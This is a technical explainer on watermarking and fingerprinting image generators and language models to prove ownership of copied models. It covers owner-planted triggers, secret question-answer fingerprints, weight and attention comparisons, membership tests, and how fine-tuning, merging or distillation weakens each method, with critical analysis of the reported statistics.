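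The prompt scores are not probabilities that a trigger is present. A score of 96% means that a word is about three times as surprising in context as on its own. Surprisal is never negative, so the formula cannot give a score below 50%, yet Qi and colleagues report 12.5% for their own watermark, which has no trigger. Their actual calculation must include a step that the formula leaves out. The audit shows convincingly that these triggers look strange, but not that a host could filter them out without blocking many paying customers. People who use image generators often type misspellings, invented names and rare strings, including the rare words that DreamBooth ties to a personal subject.

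Wang and colleagues found that longer triggers held up better under later fine-tuning, but a longer trigger would probably also be easier to notice.

### Secret questions for language models

The owner of a language model can train it on secret pairs of questions, called keys, and unusual answers. The verifier then asks the questions and counts the matching answers. Keys made of random tokens do little harm to the model, but anyone hosting it can easily filter them out. Keys in natural English are harder to filter because they look like customers' questions, but training the model to answer them with random words damages its general ability.

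Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, kept the English keys but changed the answers. They ranked the possible next words after each key by the probability the original model gave them. They skipped the top words that together accounted for 80% of the probability, then picked one of the next three at random. If the key were "The best pet for a small flat is a", the model might give "cat" and "dog" high probabilities, and the owner might choose "rabbit". This answer makes sense, so training has less to change, but the model would not normally give it. On average, the original model gave the chosen answers a probability of only 1.4%.

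The owner then fine-tunes the model to give these answers. To limit the damage, the owner averages the new weights with the original ones after each training step, with the originals counting for 75%, and mixes text that the original model wrote into the training data. With 1,024 pairs and both precautions, the model scored 61.1 on a set of standard benchmarks, compared with 55.8 when the answers were random words. Without the precautions, it scored 58.0, or 43.5 with random words.

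The method put 24,576 key-answer pairs into Llama 3.1 8B without significantly reducing the model's ability. Using English keys with random answers markedly reduced ability beyond 256 pairs. Owners want many pairs so that they can replace the keys exposed in earlier tests.

More pairs also make the statistics easier. The owner picked each answer at random from $k$ candidates, so an unrelated model can match it with probability at most $1/k$, provided the choice stayed secret. If the owner claims a model only when more than $m$ of $M$ answers match, then

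$$\text{false-positive rate}\le\exp\!\left(-\frac{2}{M}\left(m-\frac{M}{k}\right)^2\right).$$

With $k=3$ and 100 pairs, the owner needs more than 60 matches to keep the false-positive rate below one in a million. With 1,024 pairs, the owner needs more than 426, or about 42%. An owner with many pairs can therefore lose over half of them to later fine-tuning and still exceed the threshold. The bound is conservative, since an unrelated model will usually give one of the likely answers that the owner skipped.

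Owners can also put a different set of pairs in each customer's copy to find out who leaked the model. Customers could work together to compare their copies' answers and refuse any question on which the copies disagree. Nasery and colleagues prevent this by assigning each pair to a random share of the copies, so that some pairs appear in every copy the group holds. The owner gives each copy a point for every matching answer assigned to it, then accuses the customer whose copy has the most points. In a simulation with 2,048 copies, they put each pair in about 24% of the copies. With more than 2,048 pairs in total, or about 500 per copy, the owner almost always identified at least one member of a group of three. The number of pairs needed grows very quickly with the size of the group, but a larger group also needs more computation because it has to run every copy on every question.

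### A watermark in every picture

If a generator takes no prompt, or its owner doesn't want to depend on a query that a host can block, the owner can mark every picture instead. Zhao and colleagues did this for small diffusion models by stamping a bit string on all the training pictures and then training the model from scratch. The model learned the stamp, and a decoder read a 64-bit string from its pictures with 99.9% accuracy. But the stamp makes the training pictures less natural, and longer strings do more harm. Retraining is also far too expensive for a model like Stable Diffusion, so Zhao and colleagues used a trigger there.

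*Wide Flat Minimum Watermarking* avoids changing the training pictures. The owner first trains an image-watermarking encoder and decoder, then freezes the decoder and uses it to coach the generator of a generative adversarial network. The generator's loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}+\gamma\,\mathrm{BCE}\big(w,\,D_w(G_\theta(x))\big).$$

The first part of the loss rewards realistic pictures. The second part is a binary cross-entropy that grows as the decoder $D_w$'s output for the generator's picture $G_\theta(x)$ gets further from the owner's 100-bit string $w$. The decoder has to stay frozen, because otherwise it could learn to output $w$ for any picture.

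The name of the method comes from its next step. At each round of training, the owner makes four copies of the generator, adds small random changes to the weights of each, and computes the watermark loss on those copies. The update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\frac{\alpha}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\nabla\mathcal{L}_w(\theta+\delta_i)-\beta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}(\theta),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_w$ is the watermark part and each $\delta_i$ is a random change no larger than a set limit. Training then settles in a region where the watermark stays readable even if the weights shift somewhat, called a wide flat minimum. Blur, noise and compression, applied to the pictures before decoding, prepare the mark for ordinary image processing in the same way.

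The owner keeps the bit string and the decoder secret. The verifier decodes any picture from the suspect service and counts the bits that match the string. Requiring at least 74 matches out of 100 keeps the chance of a false match to about one in a million. The decoder recovered 99.9% of the bits correctly from StyleGAN2, a face generator, and 96.8% from SPADE, which turns labelled layouts into scenes.

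If the model marks every picture it generates, nobody has to send a suspicious query to check for the mark, but the owner has less control over who sees marked pictures. Every customer receives them, whether they want them or not, and anyone can collect thousands to study. With a trigger, outsiders see no marked pictures until they learn the trigger.

### A watermark in the weights

In the weight watermark of Uchida and colleagues, the secret matrix could be any matrix, so an adversary could take a finished model, choose some bits and search for a matrix that produces them. Yao, Song and Jin (2026) close this gap in *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* with NeuralMark, which ties the bits to the key and also uses them to choose which weights carry the mark.

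The owner draws a random matrix $K$ as the secret key and hashes it to get 256 bits, $b=H(K)$. Finding a key that hashes to chosen bits is impractical, so neither the owner nor a forger can pick the bits.

The owner then lists the weights of one layer, repeats the bits along the whole list, and keeps only the weights paired with a 1. Yao and colleagues give an example with 16 weights, where the owner's bits are 1010 and an adversary's are 0110. After one round, each keeps eight weights, and four of them are the same. After a second round on the remaining weights, each keeps four, with none in common. An adversary who writes a second watermark into the layer will therefore mostly change weights the owner didn't select. The experiments use four rounds, which leave about a sixteenth of the layer's weights.

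The owner averages the remaining weights in groups to get a shorter list $\tilde{w}$, and trains the model with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{BCE}\big(b,\ \sigma(\tilde{w}K)\big),$$

so that it does its normal job while the product $\tilde{w}K$ comes to encode the bits. A positive entry stands for 1 and a negative one for 0. To verify, the authority recomputes the hash from the key, applies the same filter to the suspect's weights and compares the bits.

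Yao and colleagues require a match of at least 88.29%, which means at least 227 of the 256 bits. The chance that a random key matches this well is below $2^{-128}$, or about 3 in $10^{39}$. A threshold that a random key passes one time in a million would be far too low, because a forger with a copy of the model can try millions of keys on an ordinary computer. With SleeperMark, a claimant could run a comparable search if they chose the message and the decoder after the dispute began, but nobody can if the owner fixed both beforehand.

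Yao and colleagues tested NeuralMark on image classifiers and on GPT-2, but not on image generators. It could be applied to image generators, since it needs only a layer with enough weights, but its effect on image quality is unknown.

### What marking costs

The usual measure of picture quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones. A lower FID is better. Its value depends on which pictures the tester compares and how many, so only figures from the same experiment are comparable. The table gives results from Wang and colleagues, *Wide Flat Minimum Watermarking*, and Yao and colleagues.

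| Method | Model | Measure | Without mark | With mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WatermarkDM | Stable Diffusion v1.4 | FID | 16.24 | 19.07 |
| SleeperMark | Stable Diffusion v1.4 | FID | 16.24 | 16.72 |
| SleeperMark | DeepFloyd-IF | FID | 12.91 | 13.03 |
| Wide flat minimum | StyleGAN2 | FID | 5.28 | 5.36 |
| Wide flat minimum | SPADE | FID | 46.80 | 50.59 |
| NeuralMark | ResNet-18 classifier, 100 classes | Accuracy (higher is better) | 76.23% | 76.34% |
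| NeuralMark | GPT-2 medium | BLEU text score (higher is better) | 68.70 | 67.73 |

Most of these drops in image quality are small. Another GAN watermark in the same StyleGAN2 experiment scored 5.16, better than the model without a watermark, so a difference of 0.08 is probably noise. The SPADE result looks worse, but it comes from too few images to be reliable.

WatermarkDM appears to damage the model most, but the amount varies between studies. Qi and colleagues measured a rise from 25.23 to 26.27, about a third of the rise Wang and colleagues found. Wang and colleagues set the penalty on weight changes to $10^{-7}$, whereas Zhao and colleagues recommended $10^{-3}$. The two programs may scale the penalty differently, but a weaker penalty would explain the extra damage. SleeperMark did better in both comparisons, with a rise of 0.48 in one and 0.62 in the other.

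When an owner stamps a bit string into every training picture, longer strings change the pictures more. Zhao and colleagues measured this change as the FID between the stamped pictures and the originals. For pictures 32 pixels wide, the FID was 0.51 with 4 bits, 4.34 with 64 and 5.36 with 128. For faces 64 pixels wide, it was only 2.77 with 64 bits, as larger pictures have more room for a message. The 4-bit string changes the pictures little but is useless as evidence, since one unmarked picture in 16 would match it perfectly.

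The methods differ far more in the computation they need for training than in quality. WatermarkDM takes 15 minutes on four processors, which is negligible beside the training of Stable Diffusion. SleeperMark also starts from the finished model, but the owner has to train the encoder and decoder first and generate 10,000 pictures for the second stage. The wide-flat-minimum method also fine-tunes a finished generator, and computes the watermark loss four times at every step. Stamping the training data takes the most computation. Zhao and colleagues trained their small models on eight high-end processors, showing each one 200 to 250 million pictures, and an owner who wanted a new string would have to start again.

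## Can ownership be shown for a model that was never marked?

An owner has to add a watermark before releasing a model, so watermarking can't be used for models already published, as Hu, Jiang and colleagues point out in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*. The owner of such a model can only look for a fingerprint. This doesn't change the model, so it loses no quality. By comparison, Jiang and colleagues list a rise in FID of 4.87 for a method that stamps a message into all the training pictures of a small generator.

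Fingerprints have already played a part in real disputes. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *SoK*, a survey of these methods for language models, that fingerprinting helped reveal the copying of MiniCPM. They add that several studies have used it to suggest that a well-known open model may derive from Qwen 2.5.

The drawback is that the owner did not choose the trace. When an owner draws a 48-bit message at random, a formula gives the chance that an unrelated model matches it. Most fingerprints have no such formula, because unrelated models can resemble each other for reasons such as similar designs and training data. The owner has to set the threshold for a match by measuring how alike unrelated models usually are, so the threshold is only as good as the models or data used.

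### Reading a language model's weights

A verifier with both sets of weights can compare them directly. One method, HuRef, multiplies certain weight matrices together so that the results stay the same when someone reorders the model's internal units. Another, PDF, measures how widely the attention weights vary in each layer and compares the two models' patterns across all layers.

Shao and colleagues tested these and six other methods on LeaFBench, a benchmark they built from 149 language models in seven families. It includes fine-tuned, merged and compressed versions that other people had published, and models running under different prompts and settings. Pairing each of 13 protected models with all 149 gives 1,937 cases in which the right answer is known. The main measure, AUC (area under the curve), is the probability that a randomly chosen derivative scores higher than a randomly chosen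 unrelated model, which is 0.5 for a method that guesses.

| Method | What it compares | Access | AUC | Copies detected at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF | Spread of attention weights by layer | Weights | 0.995 | 99.2% |
| HuRef | Products of weight matrices | Weights | 0.994 | 94.3% |
| REEF | Internal activity on the same inputs | Weights | 0.896 | 63.4% |
| Gradient | How the weights would change in training | Weights | 0.798 | 37.4% |
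| TRAP | Answers to specially optimised prompts | Queries | 0.712 | 22.7% |
| MET | Statistical distribution of answers | Queries | 0.654 | 35.6% |
| LLMmap | Answers to hand-picked questions | Queries | 0.632 | 25.3% |
| SEF | Average meaning of answers | Queries | 0.581 | 28.2% |

The two methods that read the weights perform far better than the four limited to queries. In tests by Shao and colleagues, both perfectly separated copies from unrelated models for every protected model except TinyLlama. The four query-limited methods missed most copies at a 1% false-positive rate. TRAP has the best AUC of the four but detects the fewest copies, so AUC is a poor guide to how a method performs when false accusations must be rare. TRAP's performance also depends heavily on which model is protected. For Qwen2.5-14B, its AUC was 0.889 when the protected model was the version trained to follow instructions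 and 0.504 when it was the base model. Shao and colleagues suggest that base models give more random answers.

These scores may not carry over to other models. When Yang and colleagues ran HuRef and PDF on a different set of suspects, HuRef's AUC ranged from 0.903 to 0.960 and PDF's from 0.841 to 0.954. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that methods of this kind, designed for text models, are much worse at identifying models that also handle images. LeaFBench is also too small to establish a one-in-a-million false-positive rate, but Shao and colleagues describe a method, MDIR, that calculates from theory how likely two sets of weights are to match by chance.

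### Comparing where two models direct their attention

Long retraining can change a model's weights so much that they no longer resemble the original weights. *AttnDiff* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similarity of only 0.505 when the weights of Llama 2 7B are compared directly with those of Llemma-7B, a version trained on another 700 billion tokens. The paper proposes comparing how the two models react to a small change in a sentence.

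Each layer of a language model contains several attention heads. When a head processes a token, it divides its attention among that token and the earlier ones, in shares that add up to one. For a text of $N$ tokens, the shares fill an $N \times N$ table $A$. Zhang and colleagues write 60 pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "parallel lines never intersect" and "parallel lines always intersect". They run both sentences through the model and subtract the first sentence's table, $A$, from the second's, $\tilde{A}$. The difference, $\Delta A = \tilde{A} - A$, is the shift in attention that the changed word caused.

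From each head's table of differences they keep the three largest singular values, which measure the strength of the main patterns in the table. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads therefore gives 3,072 numbers for each pair of sentences, and all the pairs together give a matrix $F$ with 60 rows. If a thief has deleted some layers, the stolen model's matrix $F'$ has fewer columns and can't be compared with $F$ entry by entry. Zhang and colleagues instead calculate how similar each row is to every other row of the same matrix. This gives a $60 \times 60$ table for any model, $K = FF^\top$ for one and $K' = F'F'^\top$ for the other. After centring both tables to remove average effects, they compute

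$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\bar{K}\bar{K}')}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(\bar{K}\bar{K})\,\mathrm{tr}(\bar{K}'\bar{K}')}},$$

where $\mathrm{tr}$ adds up the diagonal of a matrix. The score (centered kernel alignment) runs from 0 to 1, and is 1 when the two tables agree up to scale.

Llemma-7B scored 0.986 against Llama 2 7B. Versions of Llama 2 that developers had pruned to 1.3 billion parameters scored at least 0.988, although direct weight comparisons found little or nothing in common. The result for FuseLLM-7B is harder to interpret. Its developers combined three models through their output probabilities instead of averaging their weights, and it scored 0.996 against Llama 2 but also 0.785 against the unrelated MPT-7B. If "derived" means that the suspect inherited weights, the second score could lead a verifier to conclude wrongly that FuseLLM-7B was derived from MPT-7B.

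How often the test wrongly flags an unrelated model depends on the threshold. Zhang and colleagues tried four thresholds on 36 derivatives of Llama 2 and 33 unrelated models. At 0.25 they caught every derivative, but the precision of 0.82 implies that they also flagged 8 of the 33 unrelated models, or 24%. Their abstract reports scores above 0.98 for related models and below 0.22 for unrelated ones, which can't hold for all the models they tested. At 0.90 they flagged no unrelated model but missed 8 of the 36 derivatives. With only 33 unrelated models, zero false alarms is still compatible with an actual false-positive rate of almost 9%. Their method's AUC over all 69 models was 0.988. REEF's was 0.987 on the same models but only 0.896 on LeaFBench, so this set was probably easier.

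Zhang and colleagues also ran one small attack on the fingerprint, using two related Gemma 2 models. The attacker knew some of the sentence pairs and trained the stolen model so that its attention shifted less on them. When the attacker knew 12 of the 60 pairs, the score on those pairs fell from 0.992 to 0.738, but on 60 fresh pairs it stayed at 0.991. Keeping some pairs secret therefore helped against this attacker, who trained for only 96 steps and did not target the CKA score directly.

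### Comparing probabilities through queries

An owner who can't access the suspect model's weights has only the model's answers, which vary because it picks words at random. Yang and colleagues use the probability that the protected model assigns to each answer, which is steadier than the wording. If the suspect is a copy, the protected model tends to assign a high probability to each of its answers, because the two models have similar probabilities.

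The owner scores each of the suspect's answers under the protected model and three public references. For a prompt $x$ and an answer made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, model $j$ gives a row of numbers

$$\left[\log P_j(y_1 \mid x),\ \log P_j(y_2 \mid x, y_1),\ \dots\right],$$

up to 1,024 tokens long. The four rows form a table in which a copy's answer should suit the protected model better than the references.

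A small neural network turns each table into a point in space. To train it, Yang and colleagues had the protected model and the three references answer 500 prompts three times each, and taught the network to place answers from the same model close together. The average point for each model is its centre $c$. For a suspect, they average the points from 20 answers to get $\bar{z}$ and calculate

$$\text{score} = \frac{\exp(\kappa \cos(\bar{z}, c_s))}{\sum_m \exp(\kappa \cos(\bar{z}, c_m))}\cdot \cos(\bar{z}, c_s).$$

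Here $c_s$ is the protected model's centre, $m$ runs over all four models, and $\cos$ measures how closely two directions agree. The constant $\kappa$ controls how sharply the score distinguishes between the models. The fraction is large when the suspect is closer to the protected model than to the references, and the last factor lowers the score if the suspect is not very close to any of the four models.

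Yang and colleagues set the threshold at the midpoint between the average score of known derivatives and the average score of known unrelated models. On models held back for testing, the verdicts were right 94% to 96% of the time for three reasoning models and 82% to 90% for three ordinary ones. The midpoint is a crude choice because it doesn't account for how widely each group's scores vary and isn't set to achieve a particular false-positive rate. An owner also needs some known derivatives to calculate it, and may have to make them.

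The AUC was between 0.946 and 0.987 for the reasoning models. Among the ordinary models, it was 1.000 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.985 for Mistral-7B and 0.822 for Llama 3.1 8B. These figures are better than any query method achieved on LeaFBench, but part of the difference comes from which suspect models were tested. LLMmap, for instance, scored 0.632 on LeaFBench and 0.924 here on the derivatives of one reasoning model. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) instead estimates from queries how strongly a model's answers respond to small changes in the prompt. Its AUC in the tests by Yang and colleagues was between 0.685 and 0.832.

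Merging is a serious weakness. For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, Yang and colleagues tested one suspect made by blending its weights with another model's. The AUC was 0.114, so this real derivative usually scored below unrelated models. Blending had diluted the protected model's probabilities so much that a reference model assigned the answers a higher probability than the merged model did. One merged model isn't enough to show how often this happens, but a thief can merge models with little compute.

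The choice of references could also make an innocent developer look guilty. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B learned to reason from answers written by the larger DeepSeek-R1. If a developer trained an unrelated model on the same kind of answers, its text could suit the protected model better than it suits the three references, Gemma, Phi and Ministral, without any theft of weights. Replacing Gemma with another reference barely changed the results, but that swap doesn't test this case. A careful owner would include a reference also trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. Yang and colleagues recommend treating a match as supporting evidence, not definitive proof.

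### Using private training images as evidence

An owner can also test a model for traces of its training examples. However, models trained on similar data learn similar things. In *Holmes*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that this can lead a test for image classifiers to wrongly flag an independent model. They try to remove what the models have in common by training altered versions of the owner's model and studying where the outputs differ.

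Membership is Ownership, the method of Jiang and colleagues, relies on training images that the owner keeps private. It therefore doesn't suit a company that trained its generator only on pictures from the public web. Stock photographs would also be a poor choice, since an innocent rival may have bought the same ones.

The test measures how well a diffusion model restores an image after noise is added. From the model's noise prediction, the verifier estimates the clean image $\hat{x}_0$ with the same rearranged noising formula that SleeperMark uses, and computes the average squared error:

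$$e_t(x) = \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x}_0\rVert_2^2}{H \times W \times C}.$$

$H$, $W$ and $C$ are the image's height, width and number of colour channels. A model usually restores its training images more accurately than new ones. Because the error depends heavily on how much noise the verifier adds, Jiang and colleagues measure it at 50 random noise levels and take the 25th percentile of the errors as the image's score $s(x)$. For Stable Diffusion, they measure the error on the compressed version of the image.

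A plain blue sky is easy for any model to restore, so a single threshold for all images would be unfair. Jiang and colleagues train a network to predict, for each image, what the score would be if the model had never seen it. The training images for this network come from the same kind of data but are not in the owner's training set. The network assumes that $\log(1+s(x))$ follows a normal distribution and outputs its mean $\mu(x)$ and spread $\sigma(x)$. The threshold is

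$$\hat{q}_\alpha(x) = \mu(x) + \sigma(x)\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\alpha = 0.001$, an image counts as a hit if its log score is at least 3.09 standard deviations below the prediction. An unseen image should do that once in a thousand times. To steady the threshold, they average the predictions of 50 such networks.

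On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the AUC was 0.982. This AUC compares images rather than models. In about 98% of random pairs of a training image and an unseen image, the training image scored as more familiar under the owner's model. The AUC was 0.975 on CIFAR-100 and 0.999 on STL-10, two other sets of photographs, and 0.879 on the CelebA set of faces. For three fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion, it was at least 0.991.

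### How many hits are enough

The first criterion for a positive verdict is that the suspect gets more hits on the private images than chance would explain. For CIFAR-10 the owner has 5,000 private images. If each has a 0.001 chance of a hit, an innocent model should get about 5. Jiang and colleagues require a result with a probability below one in a million. The probability of at least $k$ hits is

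$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{i=k}^{5000}\binom{5000}{i}\,0.001^i\,0.999^{5000-i}.$$

This probability is 1.4 in a million for 19 hits and 0.34 in a million for 20, so 20 hits are enough to show ownership. The owner's model recognises 75.3% of its training images at this setting, which would give about 3,765 hits.

The gap between 20 and 3,765 shows that the signal is strong, but also that the threshold is badly placed. The calculation is correct only if unseen images produce a hit one time in a thousand, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. The table shows what happens to an innocent model if the rate is higher.

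| True chance of a hit | Expected hits | Probability of 20 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 | About 1 in 3 million |
| 0.002 | 10 | About 1 in 300 |
| 0.003 | 15 | About 12% |
| 0.004 | 20 | About 53% |

A fourfold error in calibration would therefore flag an innocent model more often than not. A modest mistake could cause such an error. If the scores follow a normal distribution but the network predicts a spread 14% too small, the chance of a hit rises from 0.001 to 0.004.

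Collecting more private images makes the test more sensitive to this error. With 1,000 images, as for STL-10, the threshold is 10 hits, and a fourfold error would make the test wrongly flag an innocent model just under 1% of the time. The same error would raise that rate to 53% with 5,000 images. The formula also treats images as independent, but hits will cluster if the private set contains many similar pictures and the suspect model happens to restore that kind of picture well.

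Some error can be expected because Jiang and colleagues fit the thresholds once for each owner's model and then apply them to the suspects. An unrelated generator that restores all such images more accurately could get extra hits on images outside its training data. The network also receives a summary of the measured errors, which may correct for part of this, but one result hints that the correction is incomplete. When Jiang and colleagues added strong random noise to the owner's weights, the AUC fell slightly, but the share of private images that counted as hits rose from 75.3% to 79.6%. The noise probably shifted the scores relative to the fixed thresholds, and such a shift could affect unseen images as well.

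Jiang and colleagues tested this criterion on only one model that had never seen the private images, which they trained from scratch on the owner's generated pictures. Its hit rate was 0.000 to three decimal places, or at most 2 hits out of 5,000, so in this case the thresholds were stricter than intended. They did not test a generator from an unrelated developer.

Both problems have simple remedies. Since a real copy produces thousands of hits, the owner could require 500. The test would still easily flag a stolen model with 3,700 hits, and it would clear an innocent one even if the true chance of a hit were 50 times the intended 0.001. The verifier could also count the hits that public reference models get on the same private images. The protocol already uses these models, but only for the second criterion.

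### What the second criterion tests

For the second criterion, the verifier subtracts a reference's score from the owner's on each private image, then divides the average difference by the standard deviation of the differences. The absolute value of this ratio, $|d|$, must be greater than 2 for every reference, and the p-value from a t-test must be below one in a million.

This calculation does not involve the suspect, so the owner would get the same result whoever it accused, and the result does not protect an innocent developer. Jiang and colleagues likewise attribute the limit on false accusations to the first criterion alone. The second criterion is a check on the accuser, because a claimant whose model never trained on the images should fail it.

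The gap between the owner's model and a reference doesn't measure memorization alone either, because a reference can restore the private images badly if it is a poor match for them, not just because it never saw them. On STL-10, the gap was 87.3 for a reference trained on smaller pictures, but only 41.5 for an untrained network with random weights. Memorization can't explain why the trained reference produced the larger gap. Subtracting the gap measured on images that neither model had seen would isolate the effect of memorization.

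The Stable Diffusion owners had fine-tuned the public model on 1,000 photographs, and $|d|$ was only 2.36 to 2.61 against that public model and 2.44 to 2.65 against an anime generator with the same base. Only an untrained network was clearly separated, with $|d|$ of about 19. Jiang and colleagues don't derive the threshold of 2 from an error rate, and all three owners' claims would have failed at a threshold of 3. Most businesses that adapt an open image generator are in the same position as these owners.

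### Altered copies and distilled copies

The fingerprint withstood every change to the stolen weights for which Jiang and colleagues report scores. They made four changes to the CIFAR-10 model:

| Change | AUC | Private images that count as hits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.982 | 75.3% |
| Fine-tuning to match image features | 0.982 | 75.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.981 | 75.4% |
| Weak random noise in the weights | 0.981 | 74.4% |
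| Strong random noise in the weights | 0.976 | 79.6% |

They also fine-tuned the Stable Diffusion models with LoRA in twelve configurations and report that the signal persisted.

None of these attacks was aimed at the statistic. The first kind of fine-tuning is the most aggressive, but it pushes the generated pictures towards the training data without targeting the restoration error. An adversary who had read the paper could train the model to restore images slightly less accurately at the noise levels where it does best, since the 25th percentile depends on those. The adversary wouldn't need to know which images are private, because raising the error on all similar images would raise it on the private ones too. It is not known whether the model would still generate good pictures afterwards. The AUC of 0.976 is therefore evidence of robustness to fine-tuning and random damage, but not to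 an informed adversary.

Distillation defeats the test. Jiang and colleagues generated 50,000 pictures with the stolen model and trained a new model, the student, on them from scratch. The AUC for the student was 0.492, no better than guessing, and the protocol rejected the ownership claim. The student had learned from the owner's model without seeing the private images, and it contained none of the stolen weights. The verdict is correct under their threat model, which excludes distillation. They report no quality score for the student's pictures, so it is unknown how much image quality, if any, an adversary would lose by distilling.

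The LeaFBench results leave open whether language-model fingerprints do better. HuRef and PDF perfectly identified the benchmark's models labelled as distilled, but Shao and colleagues count a model as derived only if it inherits a substantial part of the original's parameters. Those models therefore started from the protected weights, and a student that started from its own weights would be much harder to identify.

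Hu and Pang, in *Ownership Infringement Detection for Generative Adversarial Networks against Model Stealing*, design a test for models copied by training on another model's outputs. They found that earlier watermarks and fingerprints for generative adversarial networks failed against this kind of copying. In their method, the owner simulates the theft by training a substitute on its own model's pictures, and also trains an independent generator on separate data of the same kind. The owner then trains a classifier to tell pictures by the original and the substitute from pictures by the independent generator, and the verifier runs it on the suspect's output. The verifier doesn't need the suspect's weights or special queries. The false-positive rate depends on whether the owner's independent generator resembles those that honest competitors build, and a competitor's generator with a different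 design or better training data may not resemble it.

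## How does ordinary fine-tuning differ from editing the weights to escape verification?

A rival who keeps the owner's weights instead of distilling the model will probably change those weights, either for business reasons or to escape detection. Personalisation fine-tuning is further training that adapts a model to a new subject, style or task. Adaptive modification is a change meant to make the ownership test fail while keeping the model useful. Qi and colleagues point out that earlier work on watermarks for text-to-image models implicitly assumed that adversaries would only personalise their copies.

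### What each kind of change tries to achieve

Let $\theta_w$ be the weights of the watermarked model at release. Personalisation starts from these weights and looks for new ones that minimise the error on a new dataset $D$:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),\,y)\big].$$

Here $f_\theta(x)$ is the model's output for input $x$, $y$ is the output the user wants, and $\ell$ measures the error. For a diffusion model, $x$ is a noisy image with its prompt and $y$ is the noise. For a language model, $x$ is the text so far and $y$ is the next token. The formula doesn't include the watermark, so training can damage it only by accident, when changes that help with the new task also disturb the weights the watermark depends on.

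An adaptive adversary puts the watermark into the objective. Let $V(\theta)$ be the verification score, such as the average number of message bits the decoder reads correctly, and let $\delta$ be the change to the weights. The adversary wants

$$\min_{\delta}\ V(\theta_w+\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad Q(\theta_w+\delta)\ \ge\ Q(\theta_w)-q,$$

where $Q$ measures the model's quality and $q$ is the largest loss of quality the adversary will accept. Measuring quality is slow, however. Qi and colleagues generated 50,000 pictures to do it for their watermarked models. Researchers therefore often limit how far the weights may move instead:

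$$\min_{\delta}\ V(\theta_w+\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon.$$

The distance $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the weights, and $\varepsilon$ is the distance budget. *Towards Robust Model Watermark via Reducing Parametric Vulnerability* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies this version for image classifiers and sets the budget as a fraction of the length of the original weight vector, so that networks of different sizes are comparable.

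A thief has no reason to care about the distance between the original and altered weights in itself, because a small change in the wrong place can ruin a model and a large one can leave it working well. Tests that limit this distance therefore don't show whether the altered model is still worth stealing, unless they also measure its quality.

A thief may fine-tune a stolen model for ordinary reasons or edit its weights to escape verification. Suppose a rival retrains a stolen image generator on product photographs because its customers sell products online. The retraining may remove the watermark even if the rival doesn't know there is one. A more careful thief might look for a change that defeats the test without affecting the images. Lawful users often personalise models too, so a missing watermark isn't evidence of bad faith.

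Quantization, merging and pruning (deleting some of the weights) involve no new training. People usually use these methods to make a model cheaper or more capable, but a thief may also use them to try to remove the watermark.

### Image watermarks after fine-tuning

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned watermarked copies of Stable Diffusion v1.4 in several ways and checked how often they could still read the watermark. They set each test's threshold to give one false alarm per million pictures. Before fine-tuning, 87.9% of the pictures generated from WatermarkDM's trigger passed its test, and 99.8% of SleeperMark's passed.

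Four of the experiments updated all the weights, using cartoons, faces from the CelebA-HQ dataset, landscapes, or artworks from the ArtBench dataset. Others used LoRA on Naruto-style pictures, DreamBooth on photographs of one dog, and Custom Diffusion on photographs of a toy tortoise. The table gives the share of pictures that passed at the first and last checks.

| Further training | Steps | WatermarkDM | SleeperMark |
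|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, cartoons | 400, then 2,000 | 71.6%, then 0% | 99.8%, then 99.3% |
| All weights, faces | 400, then 2,000 | 13.7%, then 0% | 99.8%, then 98.4% |
| All weights, landscapes | 400, then 2,000 | 66.7%, then 0% | 99.8%, then 99.5% |
| All weights, artworks | 400, then 2,000 | 10.5%, then 0% | 99.8%, then 98.8% |
| LoRA, smallest matrices | 20, then 2,000 | 89.3%, then 0% | 99.8%, then 99.6% |
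| LoRA, largest matrices | 20, then 2,000 | 83.0%, then 0% | 99.8%, then 98.8% |
| DreamBooth | 200, then 1,000 | 82.3%, then 20.9% | 99.8%, then 98.8% |
| Custom Diffusion | 100, then 500 | 71.9%, then 0% | 99.8%, then 99.1% |

WatermarkDM lasted longest on landscapes, where 15.5% of its pictures still passed after 1,600 steps, while on faces none passed after 800. Even LoRA's small corrections removed the watermark by 2,000 steps. An ordinary customer could therefore erase this watermark with any of these methods except perhaps DreamBooth. The DreamBooth figures are erratic, rising from 25.5% at 600 steps to 32.8% at 800 before falling again, so differences of a few points mean little.

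Zhao and colleagues found that a WatermarkDM model still produced the secret picture after DreamBooth fine-tuning, but in an altered form. This is compatible with the low pass rates, because a person may recognise a picture that is too distorted to pass the numerical similarity test. The owner could still show the picture to a court, but without a false-positive rate.

SleeperMark's detection rate never fell below 98.4% during fine-tuning, as expected for a trigger unrelated to content. On faces, however, the share of pictures in which the watermark was missed rose from 0.2% to 1.6% over 2,000 steps, and much longer training might weaken the watermark further.

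Whether a watermark survives fine-tuning depends on the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, as well as the number of steps. Gan and colleagues note that many classifier watermarks were thought to survive fine-tuning because researchers had tested them only at small learning rates. One group had tried 0.001 and 0.0001. At 0.01, fine-tuning could easily erase such watermarks. A claim that a watermark survives fine-tuning is therefore reliable only for the range of settings tested.

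### Fine-tuning, merging and compression of language models

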